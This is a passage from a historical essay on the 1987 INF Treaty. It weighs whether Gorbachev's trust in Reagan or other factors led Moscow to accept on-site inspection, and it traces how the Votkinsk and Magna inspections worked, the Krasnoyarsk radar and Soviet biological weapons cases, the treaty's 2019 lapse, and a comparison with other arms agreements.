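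Wheeler and colleagues date Gorbachev's instruction to Grinevsky to the month after Chernobyl, but the Soviet delegation showed no willingness to accept inspection until late summer. Perhaps the instruction took months to overcome opposition, or the earlier date is slightly imprecise. Either way, Gorbachev made the decision before he went to Reykjavik.

### Reykjavik and the package

Before the Reykjavik summit collapsed over missile defence (SDI), the two sides made a good deal of progress on medium-range missiles. Gorbachev stopped insisting that British and French weapons be counted. Each side would remove its medium-range missiles from Europe and keep 100 warheads elsewhere. But he offered this only as part of a package with long-range weapons and limits on SDI, so when the talks on SDI failed, the rest of the package failed too.

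Gorbachev came home with a better opinion of Reagan. He told Anatoly Dobrynin, the veteran ambassador to Washington, that he could work with the president, and Chernyaev recalled that Gorbachev "never again spoke about Reagan in his inner circle as he had before". Wheeler and colleagues rely heavily on this change. In their account, Gorbachev now distinguished between Reagan, whose intentions he considered peaceful, and the hawks around Reagan, who still wanted nuclear superiority.

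Gorbachev had a good opinion of Reagan but was still not open with him. On 30 October the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, agreed to allow SDI testing anywhere except in space. This met much of the American objection at Reykjavik, but the Politburo decided to keep the concession secret until the White House explained what it meant by a "laboratory". In Washington, Shultz had heard from a Soviet official that Moscow might give way, and he wanted negotiators to discuss which tests were permissible. Weinberger opposed this and won. Shevardnadze therefore never told the Americans about the new position.

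By early 1987 Gorbachev had several reasons to drop the package. The physicists Evgeny Velikhov and Roald Sagdeev did not believe SDI would work, and Gorbachev had been telling the Politburo since the previous March to stop fearing it. In February a group of prominent Americans, including Henry Kissinger and Cyrus Vance, visited Moscow and warned that an all-or-nothing deal was impossible. Andrei Sakharov, the dissident physicist whom Gorbachev had just released from internal exile, said publicly that the two countries should negotiate on INF separately if they had to.

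The most powerful argument came from Alexander Yakovlev, one of Gorbachev's closest allies, in a memorandum of 25 February (National Security Archive, 2019). Yakovlev wrote mainly about American politics, arguing that right-wing forces dominated the administration and that Reagan was weak and short of time. If Moscow wanted any arms agreement before Reagan left office, he wrote, it had to make a major new offer soon, and it could do so without harming Soviet security. He added that the Soviet Union was about to resume nuclear testing, which would look bad in Europe, and that a bold proposal would help make up for it.

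The Politburo agreed the next day. According to the record in the National Security Archive's *On Soviet-American Relations and Negotiations on Nuclear and Space Armaments*, Gorbachev complained of "American insolence" and said that continuing the talks in their existing form "borders on a betrayal of principles". Andrei Gromyko, the former foreign minister and no friend of Reagan's, suggested taking the SS-20 missiles out of the package. Defence Minister Sergei Sokolov also supported the change. Gorbachev told them that business with the United States was difficult but "we are doomed to it". He announced the new position on 28 February.

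### From the April meeting to the double zero

Shultz went to Moscow in mid-April against the wishes of seventy senators, who were angry about reports of Soviet spying at the US embassy there. He wanted the treaty to cover shorter-range missiles as well, which could fly 500 to 1,000 kilometres. The Soviet Union had about 160 of these in service and the United States had none. Gorbachev offered to abolish them all. This became known as the double zero because it would eliminate both classes of missile. Shultz had no authority to accept, and had to insist on America's right to build shorter-range missiles of its own.

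Gorbachev also gave up the Oka, a new missile that the army was proud of and the Americans called the SS-23. The Soviets had tested it only to 400 kilometres, below the range the treaty covered. Akhromeyev normally attended such talks, but he arrived after the discussion of shorter-range missiles had ended, and nobody told him about the Oka. The next day's newspapers gave the impression that he had been there throughout. Akhromeyev and the diplomat Georgy Kornienko later wrote that Gorbachev and Shevardnadze had left him out on purpose. Sokolov called the decision a "state crime".

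On 16 April Gorbachev told the Politburo that the conversation with Shultz had been "good but empty". The National Security Archive regards the same meeting as the breakthrough in the INF talks, as does Gorbachev in his memoir. Although the Politburo remark was made at the time, it deserves less weight than most contemporary evidence. Gorbachev had just agreed to give up a missile without his generals' knowledge and left this out of his report, so he had good reason to make the meeting sound uneventful. Still, his irritation was real, and in the meeting he had accused the administration of "very real extortion from its partner". Later events probably influenced the memoir's warm description of Shultz.

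On 28 May a young West German, Mathias Rust, flew a small plane through the Soviet air defences and landed beside Red Square. Gorbachev used the embarrassment to retire about 150 senior officers, including Sokolov.

NATO took until 12 June to approve the double zero. Margaret Thatcher had doubts, and many German conservatives feared that the only nuclear missiles left would be those that could hit nothing but Germany. "The shorter the missile, the deader the German," said Volker Rühe, a leading Christian Democrat. Gorbachev presented the double zero to the Politburo on 9 July as a new policy, although he had offered it to Shultz in April. On 26 August Chancellor Helmut Kohl agreed to give up West Germany's own Pershing missiles, which removed another obstacle.

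### When Moscow agreed to inspection

Historians give different dates for the Soviet concession on inspection, largely because they are describing different steps.

| Date | Soviet step |
|---|---|
| May to September 1986 | Accepts inspection of troops and manoeuvres at Stockholm |
| September and October 1986 | Signals before and at Reykjavik that it would consider inspection for a missile treaty |
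| Late March and April 1987 | Offers inspection of missiles "anytime anywhere" |
| June 1987 | Agrees to inspection of missile factories and storage sites |

Wheeler and colleagues date the INF concession to June 1987, while Savranskaya and Blanton emphasise the offer in March. Both dates can be right, because the June concession covered particular kinds of site and the March offer was a principle. It is less clear who thought of the principle. Savranskaya and Blanton attribute it to Moscow in one passage, but in another they say the Soviets surprised the Americans by accepting a March proposal. A CIA history of the negotiations lists verification provisions alongside an American draft treaty of 4 March. Most likely the Americans asked for a great deal, perhaps expecting a refusal, and Moscow agreed within weeks and then asked for more. The two sides argued over the detailed rules until shortly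 before the signing in December.

### Was accepting inspectors an act of trust?

Wheeler and colleagues rest their case partly on Gorbachev's persistence in making concessions in 1986 and 1987, at some risk to his country and himself, although Washington offered nothing equivalent in return. They argue that he could do this because the Americans at least did not take advantage. Abraham Sofaer, Shultz's legal adviser, remembered three rules: the administration would not try to undermine the Soviet system, let other quarrels stop the arms talks, or gloat over Soviet concessions. Each time Gorbachev gave something up and came to no harm, he had more reason to believe that the next concession would be safe.

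This explains why Gorbachev kept going when he was getting so little, which a simple bargaining account does not. In *The INF Treaty in Perspective*, Greiner goes further, writing that without trust between the two leaders the missiles would never have left Europe. He cites Wheeler and colleagues for this, though, so his essay does not add independent evidence.

The way Wheeler and colleagues measure trust creates a problem. If a leader shows trust by accepting risk, Gorbachev's decision to admit inspectors cannot be used both as evidence that he trusted Reagan and as the result that his trust explains. The case needs separate evidence, from before each concession, of what he believed.

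Some evidence of this kind exists, but it fits some concessions better than others. By the time of the Stockholm agreement, Gorbachev had met Reagan only once, at Geneva, and was disappointed with him. That meeting may have given Gorbachev enough confidence to go ahead, but his view of Reagan changed more deeply at Reykjavik, after the agreement. Dropping the package did not need much trust either, since Gromyko and Sokolov supported it and Yakovlev's argument for it depended on Reagan's weakness. Moscow had little trust in Reagan's capacity to deliver, and this made Gorbachev hurry to get a treaty while he still could.

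Yakovlev's memorandum gives the trust account some indirect support. Yakovlev's urgency is easier to understand if Gorbachev thought the next president would probably be a worse partner than Reagan. But any change of president would have delayed the talks, so an impatient Soviet leader might have hurried anyway.

The concession on the Oka missile fits the trust account better. Gorbachev took a serious political risk for a treaty that Reagan might not have been able to get through the Senate. But he was also under pressure, because Shultz had warned that the United States would deploy similar missiles if the Oka stayed. And Soviet officials were hardly candid about the missile's range. Papers prepared for a meeting on 16 October 1987 put the real range of a modified version at up to 600 kilometres, and their drafters recommended keeping this from the Americans.

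Wheeler and colleagues do not quote Gorbachev defending inspection to his colleagues by saying that Reagan was trustworthy. This is only weak evidence against their argument, since he might well have avoided saying so to a suspicious Politburo. A diary entry by Chernyaev is stronger evidence against it. In January 1986 Chernyaev wrote that Gorbachev was ready to take a risk in which he had recognised "the absence of risk", because nobody would attack the Soviet Union even if it disarmed completely. A leader who believes this does not need much trust in a particular president to let inspectors in.

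Wheeler and colleagues reply that leaders and officials judge vulnerability for themselves, and that Akhromeyev and the KGB clearly thought the country was in danger. That is true, but Akhromeyev and the KGB opposed inspection. Gorbachev was the one who had to trust, and he seems to have felt that the danger was mostly to his position at home.

Reagan showed very little trust in return. He wrote to the conservative editor William Buckley in May 1987 that he still believed he was dealing with an "evil empire", and in a speech in Berlin that June he challenged Gorbachev to tear down the Wall. The State Department's *National Security Decision Directive 260* records him citing four official reports in three years on Soviet violations of earlier agreements. Reagan could accept the treaty despite these suspicions because it would let Americans check Soviet compliance. His position was therefore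 close to the view that verification replaces trust, while Gorbachev, who had more secrets to lose, was closer to the view that trust must come first.

On balance, the documents suggest that Gorbachev's improved opinion of Reagan made it easier for him to persist, and that it probably mattered most in the spring of 1987. They do not show that he would have refused inspectors without it.

### Other explanations

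The most obvious alternative explanation for why the Soviet Union accepted inspectors is its economy, which was already strained by military spending. Even a limited response to the American Strategic Defense Initiative would have cost an estimated $30–40 billion. A declassified American assessment held by the National Security Archive linked Gorbachev's arms control policy to his plans for industry. He wanted to invest in civilian machine-building, so he needed to keep the foreign threat in check. The argument over military spending had begun in the late 1970s, and Nikolai Ogarkov, then chief of the General Staff, lost his job over it in 1984.

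Wheeler and colleagues accept that Gorbachev could hardly have won support for his policies in a richer country. But the INF Treaty was a poor way to save money. It covered a small part of the arsenal, and some of the missiles were new and expensive to destroy. Larger savings would have to come from the cuts in long-range weapons that he hoped would follow.

Another explanation is that Western missiles pushed Moscow to agree. Kieninger, a historian of Shultz's diplomacy, argues that Moscow had no reason to give up its SS-20s until NATO had something to trade for them. In 1981 the Soviets refused Reagan's offer to cancel the planned American deployments if they scrapped their missiles. NATO went ahead with the deployments in November 1983, and in 1987 Moscow agreed to terms that went beyond Reagan's offer. The Pershing II frightened Soviet leaders because it could reach its targets quickly,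 and Gorbachev called the missiles "a gun pressed to our temple". Soviet officers gave the missiles' removal as their main reason for supporting the treaty.

This explains well why there was a bargain to make, but it explains the timing less well, because the Soviets first responded to the missiles by walking out of the talks. Dobrynin thought that Reagan's belligerence had "backfired" and made Moscow dig in for a long confrontation. The Pershings were as threatening in 1984 as in 1987, but it took a different Soviet leader to trade for them.

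The peace movements of the early 1980s may also deserve some credit. An essay in the Boston Review argues that American officials proposed eliminating medium-range missiles largely to calm protesters in Western Europe. Richard Burt, a senior State Department official, told one campaigner that the officials had taken the idea from the movement's banners. Some officials later said they had expected Moscow to refuse. But after defending the proposal in public for years, the United States could not easily abandon it when Gorbachev accepted. Shultz thought a reversal would be "political dynamite". Protest influenced Moscow too. When Gorbachev separated INF from the package, he told the Politburo that this would be "our response to the state of public opinion around the world".

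The protesters did not stop the missiles, which arrived on schedule in most of the countries that had agreed to take them. Their influence is clearest in the American offer and harder to find in the Soviet decision to admit inspectors, though Gorbachev wanted foreign opinion on his side and secrecy made that difficult.

Scientists were more directly involved with inspection. In the summer of 1986 Velikhov and the Soviet Academy of Sciences allowed American seismologists, working for a private environmental group, to set up instruments near the main Soviet nuclear test site in Kazakhstan. The project was meant to show that monitors could verify a test ban. It also put Americans with measuring equipment close to one of the most secret places in the country, without serious incident. Velikhov and Sagdeev then helped to persuade Gorbachev that SDI was not worth holding up a treaty for. This does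 not show that the scientists caused the INF concession, because a seismic station reveals much less than a visit to a missile factory. But the project gave Soviet leaders some experience of inspection at little risk, and it did not depend on how Gorbachev felt about Reagan.

Officials also did preparatory work. Shultz began regular meetings with Dobrynin before Gorbachev came to power, and compared the work to gardening because small problems had to be removed before they grew. In 1985 he introduced simultaneous translation to his meetings with Shevardnadze so that they could have a real conversation, and Reagan and Gorbachev adopted it at Geneva. In an interview collected by ADST, an American archive of diplomats' oral histories, assistant secretary of state Rozanne Ridgway rejected the common story that the Americans went to Reykjavik unprepared. She described arriving with a thick notebook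 of positions and possible replies. Through 1987 she haggled over details with a Soviet deputy foreign minister by telephone from her house.

Without this work, the leaders would have had no treaty text to sign. But officials also did a lot to prevent a treaty. Weinberger helped write instructions for Shultz's April trip that Shultz thought would guarantee the trip would fail. Gorbachev got his most controversial concession through by keeping his chief military expert out of the room.

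Most of these explanations account better for the removal of the missiles than for the Soviet acceptance of inspectors. The best alternative to trust as an explanation for the inspectors is probably that Gorbachev came to value secrecy less. Hunt and Reynolds suggest that older Soviet leaders, who remembered the German surprise attack of 1941, considered the size of the arsenal a vital secret. Gorbachev believed that the country needed only enough weapons for its defence, so he worried less about the Americans knowing the exact number. Chernobyl had also shown him how much harm secrecy could do. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, the disclosure cost of inspection had fallen, at least in Gorbachev's view.

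This change began before Gorbachev knew Reagan. Chernyaev had drawn up much of the new foreign policy in 1982, including withdrawing the SS-20s from Europe and making borders more open. Meeting Reagan may still have led Gorbachev to expect even less harm from inspections.

### If Grishin or Romanov had led

Historians sometimes ask what would have happened under another Soviet leader, such as Grishin or Romanov, Gorbachev's rivals for the job in 1985. Wheeler and colleagues report that Robert English thinks continued confrontation was the most likely outcome of that contest, and that Richard Ned Lebow and George Breslauer find it hard to imagine Grishin reducing tensions as Gorbachev did.

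The comparison is useful because it changes only the leader, and because Grishin could realistically have come to power. If he would have continued the confrontation with the same economy and the same Pershings, economic and military pressure cannot have been enough to produce the treaty. This judgment about Grishin is a guess based on his record, and it is more reliable for his first year than for his fifth, when a shortage of money might have changed his mind.

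The contrast with Grishin does not show that trust made the difference, because Gorbachev also differed from him in age, travels in the West, choice of advisers and ideas about security, among other things, and would have done so even if he had never met Reagan. To find out what trust contributed, historians would need a case in which Gorbachev dealt with an American president he did not like or had not met. The nearest case is Stockholm, where he agreed to inspection after a single meeting with Reagan and several months of disappointment. He would probably have let some inspectors in whoever was president, although observing an army on manoeuvres is much less intrusive than living outside a missile factory.

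## Archives: what inspection achieved and what trust missed

In July 1988 a team of Americans moved to Votkinsk, a town west of the Urals where a factory had assembled SS-20 missiles. A Soviet team moved to Magna, Utah, where a factory had made motors for the Pershing II. Rotating teams watched the two factories for almost thirteen years. When the inspectors arrived, the Soviet Union was breaking two older treaties, one on missile defence and one on biological weapons, neither of which gave foreigners the right to inspect anything. Gorbachev was responsible for Soviet policy on all three treaties from 1985 to 1991, so one can compare what Western governments learned from inspection with what they learned from knowing him.

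### How the inspections worked

Each side began by handing over a list of every missile and launcher the INF Treaty covered, with its location on 1 November 1987. The Soviet list named 133 sites and the American list 31. This was already a large disclosure, because as late as March 1987 the United States had never seen an SS-20, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Unveils Plan to Verify Missile Cuts*.

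Inspectors then checked the lists and watched the owners destroy the missiles. The Federation of American Scientists, an arms control research group, gives these numbers of inspections up to June 1994:

| Type | What the inspectors did | American | Soviet and Russian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Checked the declared numbers at each site in July and August 1988 | 117 | 34 |
| Elimination | Watched the destruction of missiles and launchers | 137 | 109 |
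| Close-out | Confirmed that a base or plant had ended its missile work | 100 | 27 |
| Short-notice | Went back to declared sites to look for missiles | 105 | 105 |
| Continuous monitoring | Watched the gate of one factory on each side | 290 | 279 |

The inspection totals are somewhat uncertain. The State Department's *Fact Sheet* (2001) counts 851 American inspections over the whole thirteen years and 540 by the Soviet Union and its successors. The second figure is lower than the 554 in the 1994 table, so the two sources must have counted differently, perhaps in how they treated the teams at the factory gates.

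Richter's *Implementing the INF-Treaty* sets out the rules for short-notice inspections. A team gave at least 16 hours' warning of its arrival but named the site only after landing. The host then had one hour to stop missiles leaving the site and nine hours to get the inspectors there. Up to ten inspectors could spend 24 hours looking into any building or vehicle large enough to hold a banned item. Only the hosts could take photographs, using the inspectors' instant camera, and each side kept a print. The inspectors reported what they had counted and measured, and their governments judged whether the other side was complying.

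Votkinsk needed permanent monitoring because the factory was still making the SS-25, a long-range missile that the treaty allowed. One stage of the SS-25 differed in length from the matching stage of the banned SS-20 by only a few centimetres, so an SS-20 could have left the factory in an SS-25 canister. Up to thirty Americans patrolled the fence, checked road and rail traffic with infrared sensors, and X-rayed missile canisters. They could have a canister opened eight times a year but could never enter the factory.

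The same problem came up at old SS-20 bases that the Soviet army had converted for the SS-25. An SS-20 carried three warheads and an SS-25 only one, so inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from outside the canister. This let them check compliance without learning how either warhead worked. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) use the example in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* to argue that AI systems still lack a comparable physical test.

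The governments also set up a Special Verification Commission, which met 26 times in thirteen years and agreed on sixteen amendments to the inspection procedures. The worst dispute began when Soviet officials at Votkinsk objected to the American X-ray scanner and sent out three railcars of missile stages without letting the Americans scan them. Secretary of State James Baker complained to Shevardnadze, and experts from both sides went to the factory and settled it within days. Richter dates the dispute to March 1989 but places it after a December 1989 agreement, so it probably happened in 1990.

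The United States had asked for on-site inspection for more than thirty years without creating an organisation that could do much of it. In 1987 it carried out one inspection under the Stockholm agreement, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A New Treaty, a New Agency*. In January 1988 Reagan ordered the Defense Department to set up an On-Site Inspection Agency, and that summer the new agency's teams carried out more than a hundred inspections in two months. The agency's first director, Roland Lajoie, recalled in *The INF Treaty* that his inspectors had complete access to the missiles before watching one destroyed at the Kapustin Yar test range.

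By May 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 889 intermediate-range and 957 shorter-range missiles, and the United States had destroyed 677 and 169. Both finished ahead of schedule. But the inspections did not cover missiles belonging to Soviet allies. In 1990 East Germany disclosed that it had SS-23s, the missile Gorbachev had given up over his generals' objections. Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria had some too, and Soviet negotiators had not mentioned any of these missiles.

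Inspection also seems to have created some trust. Richter reports that the baseline inspections largely confirmed the declared numbers, and that each side came to think better of the other's intentions. George Connell, an early American commander at Votkinsk, told The Moscow Times (2012) that he still had the greatest respect for the Soviet rocket officers he had worked with. These are memories of people who took part in a success, and they concern officers more than leaders. Still, in these accounts trust grew after the inspectors arrived, while Wheeler and his co-authors emphasise the opposite order.

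### The American retreat

The inspections were much narrower than the ones the United States had first proposed. In March 1987 its negotiators asked for short-notice visits to any suspect site, which the host country could not refuse, and for about 200 resident monitors on each side. An official told the Los Angeles Times that the Soviets could in principle demand to see CIA headquarters, but he expected both sides to show restraint because the Americans would then demand to see the KGB's. Few American officials thought Moscow would accept the whole package.

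When Gorbachev accepted the principle that spring, American agencies had to consider what Soviet inspectors might see. By August the prospect was dividing the intelligence agencies, national security adviser Frank Carlucci told reporters, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In Focus* (1987). One plan would have let inspectors into any suspect plant on two hours' notice, and some agencies wanted exemptions. Time magazine reported that the FBI, the CIA and some NATO allies resisted the proposal because they feared the Soviets might agree to it. Jack Mendelsohn of the Arms Control Association, a private group, said, "Nobody thought seriously about what the impact on us would be."

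In late August the American negotiators gave up most of the demand. They now wanted challenge inspections at only a few facilities, along with data exchanges and regular visits to missile sites. The administration explained that Moscow had since agreed to scrap all its medium-range missiles, so there would be no working factories or launch sites left to inspect.

This argument was reasonable but limited. Under the earlier plan, each side would have kept 100 warheads, and inspectors would have had to check that a permitted force was not growing. Under a complete ban, a single missile would prove a violation. But a ban does not help anyone find a hidden missile, and Carlucci had admitted that the Americans did not know how many the Soviets had hidden. The CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence on INF Monitoring* argued for the treaty but conceded that there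 was no guarantee against hidden missiles. Only inspections that could take place anywhere and could not be refused would have helped find them.

Even those inspections would have depended on other intelligence. In January 1988 the Los Angeles Times article *To Catch a Treaty Cheater* pointed out that inspectors would need satellites and electronic eavesdropping to know where to look. Under the final treaty, the United States had no right to send anyone to an undeclared site, even if satellite images showed something odd there.

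American officials had long thought of the secrets exposed by inspection as a Soviet problem. Their earlier demand for inspections had been easy to make because almost nobody expected to be subject to them. Once they imagined Soviet officers walking through a defence contractor's plant, they realized that inspection would expose American secrets too. At the Washington summit in December 1987, Marshal Akhromeyev offered inspections to count the bombs on each side's bombers, as part of a future treaty on long-range weapons. According to the record published by the National Security Archive, Paul Nitze replied, "We cannot agree to that."

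The episode also bears on whether trust has to come before inspection. Two weeks before the treaty was signed, Robert Gates, the CIA's deputy director, wrote that Gorbachev's reforms were a breathing space before Soviet military power grew further. The American government still agreed to let Soviet inspectors live outside a factory in Utah. It refused a general right to search but accepted limited inspection of declared sites, even though many of its officials deeply distrusted Moscow. Wheeler and colleagues' claim is about Gorbachev, who had a longer tradition of secrecy to overcome, so the American example limits their argument but doesn't refute it.

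### Winning the Senate

Reagan needed two-thirds of the senators present to approve the INF Treaty. He knew that verification could get a treaty into trouble, because he had attacked Jimmy Carter's SALT II treaty over it, and the Senate had never approved that treaty. In 1988 the Foreign Relations Committee backed the INF Treaty by 17 votes to 2, but a quarrel with Moscow over inspection then helped to delay the full Senate's debate (Los Angeles Times, *Way Clear for Final Senate Debate on INF Pact*). By mid-May officials had reached an understanding on nine disputed points, and the two governments exchanged notes that became part of the treaty. The Senate approved it on 27 May by 93 votes to 5 (Los Angeles Times, *Senate Approves INF Treaty, 93-5*).

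Opponents in the Senate tried to add conditions to the treaty. Jesse Helms of North Carolina wanted the president to certify that the Soviet figures for the SS-20 were accurate before the treaty took effect, but senators set this aside by 81 to 13, according to Voteview's record. They also refused, by 69 to 28, to exempt cruise missiles with conventional warheads. The Los Angeles Times' *Conservatives Rebuffed in Senate as Bid to Amend INF Treaty Text Fails* explained that negotiators had included these missiles partly because of problems with verification. A ban that exempted them would have been difficult to check.

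It is hard to say how many votes verification won. The best-known critics, including Richard Nixon and Henry Kissinger, mainly objected that the treaty would leave Western Europe facing larger Soviet conventional forces, which inspectors could not change. Reagan's reputation as an anti-communist also helped the treaty, as did Gorbachev's popularity. In a poll taken after the Washington summit, 65 per cent of Americans had a favourable impression of him. The treaty received 93 votes and might have passed with weaker inspection. But Reagan could hardly have defended a treaty with no inspectors after what he had said about Carter's, and the delay in May suggests that senators wanted the inspection rules settled before they voted.

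Inspection therefore helped with trust in capacity. Moscow had doubted that Reagan could get a treaty approved at home, and inspection gave him an answer to senators who did not share his view of Gorbachev.

### The Krasnoyarsk radar

The United States had already used satellites to catch the Soviet Union breaking another treaty. The ABM Treaty of 1972 allowed new early-warning radars only at the edge of a country's territory, facing outwards, because a radar deep inland could help guide defensive missiles. In 1983 the United States found a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, hundreds of kilometres from the nearest border. Moscow said it was for tracking objects in space.

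Gorbachev inherited the radar, and his government kept to this explanation for more than four years. It let American congressmen visit the site in September 1987, and the next month Gorbachev told Shultz that construction would stop for a year. In September 1989 Shevardnadze agreed to dismantle the radar. In October he told the Soviet parliament that the radar had openly violated the treaty, and that the leadership had taken years to learn the whole truth. Other Soviet officials later explained that the planners had chosen an inland site largely because building in the far north would have cost much more.

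By then Reagan and Gorbachev had held four summits and signed the INF Treaty, but the Soviet government had still not admitted what the radar was. Personal trust did not help detect the violation, but it may have helped end it. Gorbachev's predecessors had denied the same accusation, but he badly wanted a treaty on long-range weapons, which Washington had said it would not conclude while the radar stood. He also wanted the West to believe in his new foreign policy, and the radar made that harder.

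### The secret biological weapons programme

Biological weapons were much harder to detect from space. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans countries from developing, making or keeping them, but it has no inspectors. A government that suspected a violation could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. After signing the convention, the Soviet Union expanded its programme, much of it under a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, which American officials did not believe but could not disprove.

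The suspicion came up in the INF debate on 20 May 1988, when the Senate voted 86 to 11 to set aside an amendment that would have postponed the treaty until the president certified that Moscow was complying with the bans on biological and chemical weapons (Voteview, 1988). No president could have truthfully certified this, so the amendment would have held up the INF Treaty, which the Soviet Union went on to carry out, because the Soviet Union was violating a different treaty.

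Western governments learned the scale of the programme from Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, who defected to Britain in October 1989 and described work that included antibiotic-resistant plague. Margaret Thatcher had known Gorbachev for almost five years by then and had said that she could do business with him, but knowing him had not revealed the programme.

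Gorbachev certainly knew about the Soviet biological weapons programme by 15 May 1990, when the Politburo member Lev Zaikov set out its history for him in a memorandum. David Hoffman's *The Dead Hand* (2009), a history based partly on the papers of the Soviet official Vitaly Katayev, describes the document. Gorbachev may have known much earlier. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, wrote in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999) that Gorbachev had approved a five-year plan to expand the work. Alibek's memoir, written after he defected to the United States, is weaker evidence than a document from the time, but it would be surprising if a Soviet leader had spent five years in office without learning of a programme that employed tens of thousands of people.

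The day before Zaikov's memorandum, the American and British ambassadors had protested privately in Moscow. President Bush raised the matter with Gorbachev at Camp David in early June, and Thatcher did so in Moscow a few days later. Gorbachev did not admit the violation to either. Both governments kept the dispute out of public view because they needed Gorbachev's cooperation on German unification and arms control and feared that a scandal would help his opponents.

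Private diplomacy got American and British experts into four Biopreparat sites in January 1991, although the convention gave them no right to visit. But their hosts withheld information and denied that the work was for weapons, and the visitors had no agreed procedure to invoke. At Votkinsk, by contrast, when Soviet officials blocked the scanner, the Americans could cite an agreed text and send for engineers. The biological programme continued after Gorbachev left office, and Boris Yeltsin, the president of Russia, acknowledged it in 1992.

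It is still unclear why Gorbachev let the work continue. Perhaps he meant to end it but could not control the army and the institutes, in which case Western leaders judged his intentions correctly but overestimated his power. Or he may have wanted to keep the weapons. Western leaders could not easily tell which was true by talking to him, and the weapons posed much the same danger either way.

This programme is useful to compare with the INF missiles because Gorbachev led the Soviet Union in both cases. Inspection was not the only difference between them. Gorbachev had decided to give up the missiles, and a government that means to keep a weapon is unlikely to invite inspectors to look for it. Laboratories are also harder to inspect than missiles are to count, since a fermenter that can grow anthrax can also make vaccines. If the convention had required inspectors in 1972, Moscow would probably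 have refused to sign. Still, Gorbachev's honesty about missiles was a poor guide to his honesty about other weapons, so a leader's good record under one agreement is weak evidence that he will keep another that nobody can check.

### How the INF Treaty ended

Inspections under the INF Treaty ended as planned on 31 May 2001. The negotiators had expected ten years of inspections after the last missile was gone to be enough. The ban itself had no end date, and either side could still call a meeting of the commission, but each then had to rely on its own satellites and other intelligence to check compliance. According to Richter, the Americans were confident in their early assessments that this would be enough.

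In 2014 the Obama administration publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, later identified as the 9M729. American intelligence had found the missile without inspectors. Russia denied the charge and made counter-accusations, including that American missile-defence launchers in Romania could fire cruise missiles. Richter notes that by then the two sides had no jointly collected data to settle such disputes and could not agree on new inspections. In January 2019 Russia showed foreign officers in Moscow what it said was the missile's canister. The United States stayed away because looking at a canister could not establish the missile's range.

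President Trump announced in October 2018 that the United States would leave the INF Treaty, three months after a visibly friendly meeting with Vladimir Putin in Helsinki. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019), the treaty lapsed on 2 August 2019, six months after the United States gave formal notice. Russia then said it would not be the first to deploy the missiles the treaty had banned. It dropped that promise on 4 August 2025, citing American deployments in Europe and Asia.

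The treaty ended in a dispute over the 9M729, a missile that Russia developed after the inspectors had left. While they were at work, the main problems, such as the scanner and the allies' SS-23s, did not threaten the treaty. The old inspections would probably not have caught the 9M729 even if they had continued, although this timing suggests that the treaty failed because they had stopped. They covered sites declared in 1987 and the gate of one factory, so a new cruise missile built elsewhere could have escaped them. To deal with it, the two governments would have had to extend the inspections to new factories and new types of missile, and accept the drawbacks of disclosing more.

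A working inspection system might still have helped in a smaller way. Officials who had spent years measuring each other's missiles would have had a better chance of agreeing on a test for the 9M729, as they had agreed on one for the SS-25. The commission would also have had regular business, instead of reconvening after a long gap to discuss an accusation of cheating.

The two governments had also lost much of their interest in the treaty. By 2007 Putin was complaining that Russia could not have missiles that its neighbours were free to build. Gassert, Geiger and Wentker, in *The Reward of a Thing Well Done Is to Have Done It*, report the same reasoning about China, whose missiles the treaty did not limit, and find it surprising that the treaty lasted more than thirty years. They consider the trust between Reagan and Gorbachev key to making the treaty, but add that this trust would not have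 developed unless both sides had an interest in it.

American intelligence found both the Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk and the later Russian missile that broke the INF Treaty without inspectors, and Moscow at first denied both violations. In 1989 the Soviet Union wanted another treaty and agreed to tear the radar down. Thirty years later Russia kept the missile, and the United States, which by then had its own reasons for wanting such weapons in Asia, withdrew from the INF Treaty.

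## Comparing agreements: which outlasted the leaders who made them

The INF Treaty lapsed thirty years after Reagan left office, so his friendship with Gorbachev cannot have been sustaining it by then. Other agreements between rivals have lasted for decades or collapsed within months, and some friendly summits produced no agreement for successors to keep. The ten cases below differ in how well the leaders got along and in how each side could check the other's compliance.

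| Leaders and their relationship | Verification | Result | After a change of leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Begin and Sadat: mutual dislike | Observers in Sinai | Egyptian–Israeli peace treaty, 1979 | Still in force |
| Carter and Brezhnev: distrust | Satellites and signal interception | SALT II, 1979, which the US Senate never approved | Both sides broadly kept its limits until 1986 |
| Alfonsín and Sarney: friendly | Reciprocal visits, then mutual inspection | Argentine–Brazilian inspection agency, which their successors founded in 1991 | Still inspecting |
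| George H. W. Bush and Gorbachev: friendly but cautious | Inspections and data exchange | START I, 1991 | In force from 1994 to 2009 |
| George H. W. Bush and Gorbachev: friendly but cautious | None | Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, 1991 | Large cuts, but doubts about whether Russia finished |
| Vajpayee and Sharif: trusting | None | Lahore Declaration, 1999 | War within months, then a coup in Pakistan |
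| George W. Bush and Putin: warm | None of its own, but START I inspections until 2009 | Moscow Treaty, 2002 | New START replaced it in 2011 |
| Obama and Medvedev: warm | Up to 18 inspections a year and data exchange | New START, 2010 | Inspections stopped in 2020, and the treaty expired in 2026 |
| Obama and Khamenei: never met | International inspectors | Iran nuclear deal, 2015 | Trump left it in 2018 |
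| Trump and Kim: warm in public | None | Singapore statement, 2018, but no nuclear agreement | No agreement to inherit |

Ten cases are too few for a tally to mean much. They are also famous, and books about trust rarely cover agreements that officials negotiated quietly and kept for decades. Each case has several causes. In the roundtable by Jervis and colleagues, Stein notes that scholars often find such outcomes "over-determined", meaning that more than one route led to the same result. But the cases can still test simple rules, since one lasting peace between leaders who disliked each other is enough to refute the idea that lasting agreements require friendship.

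### Pledges without inspectors

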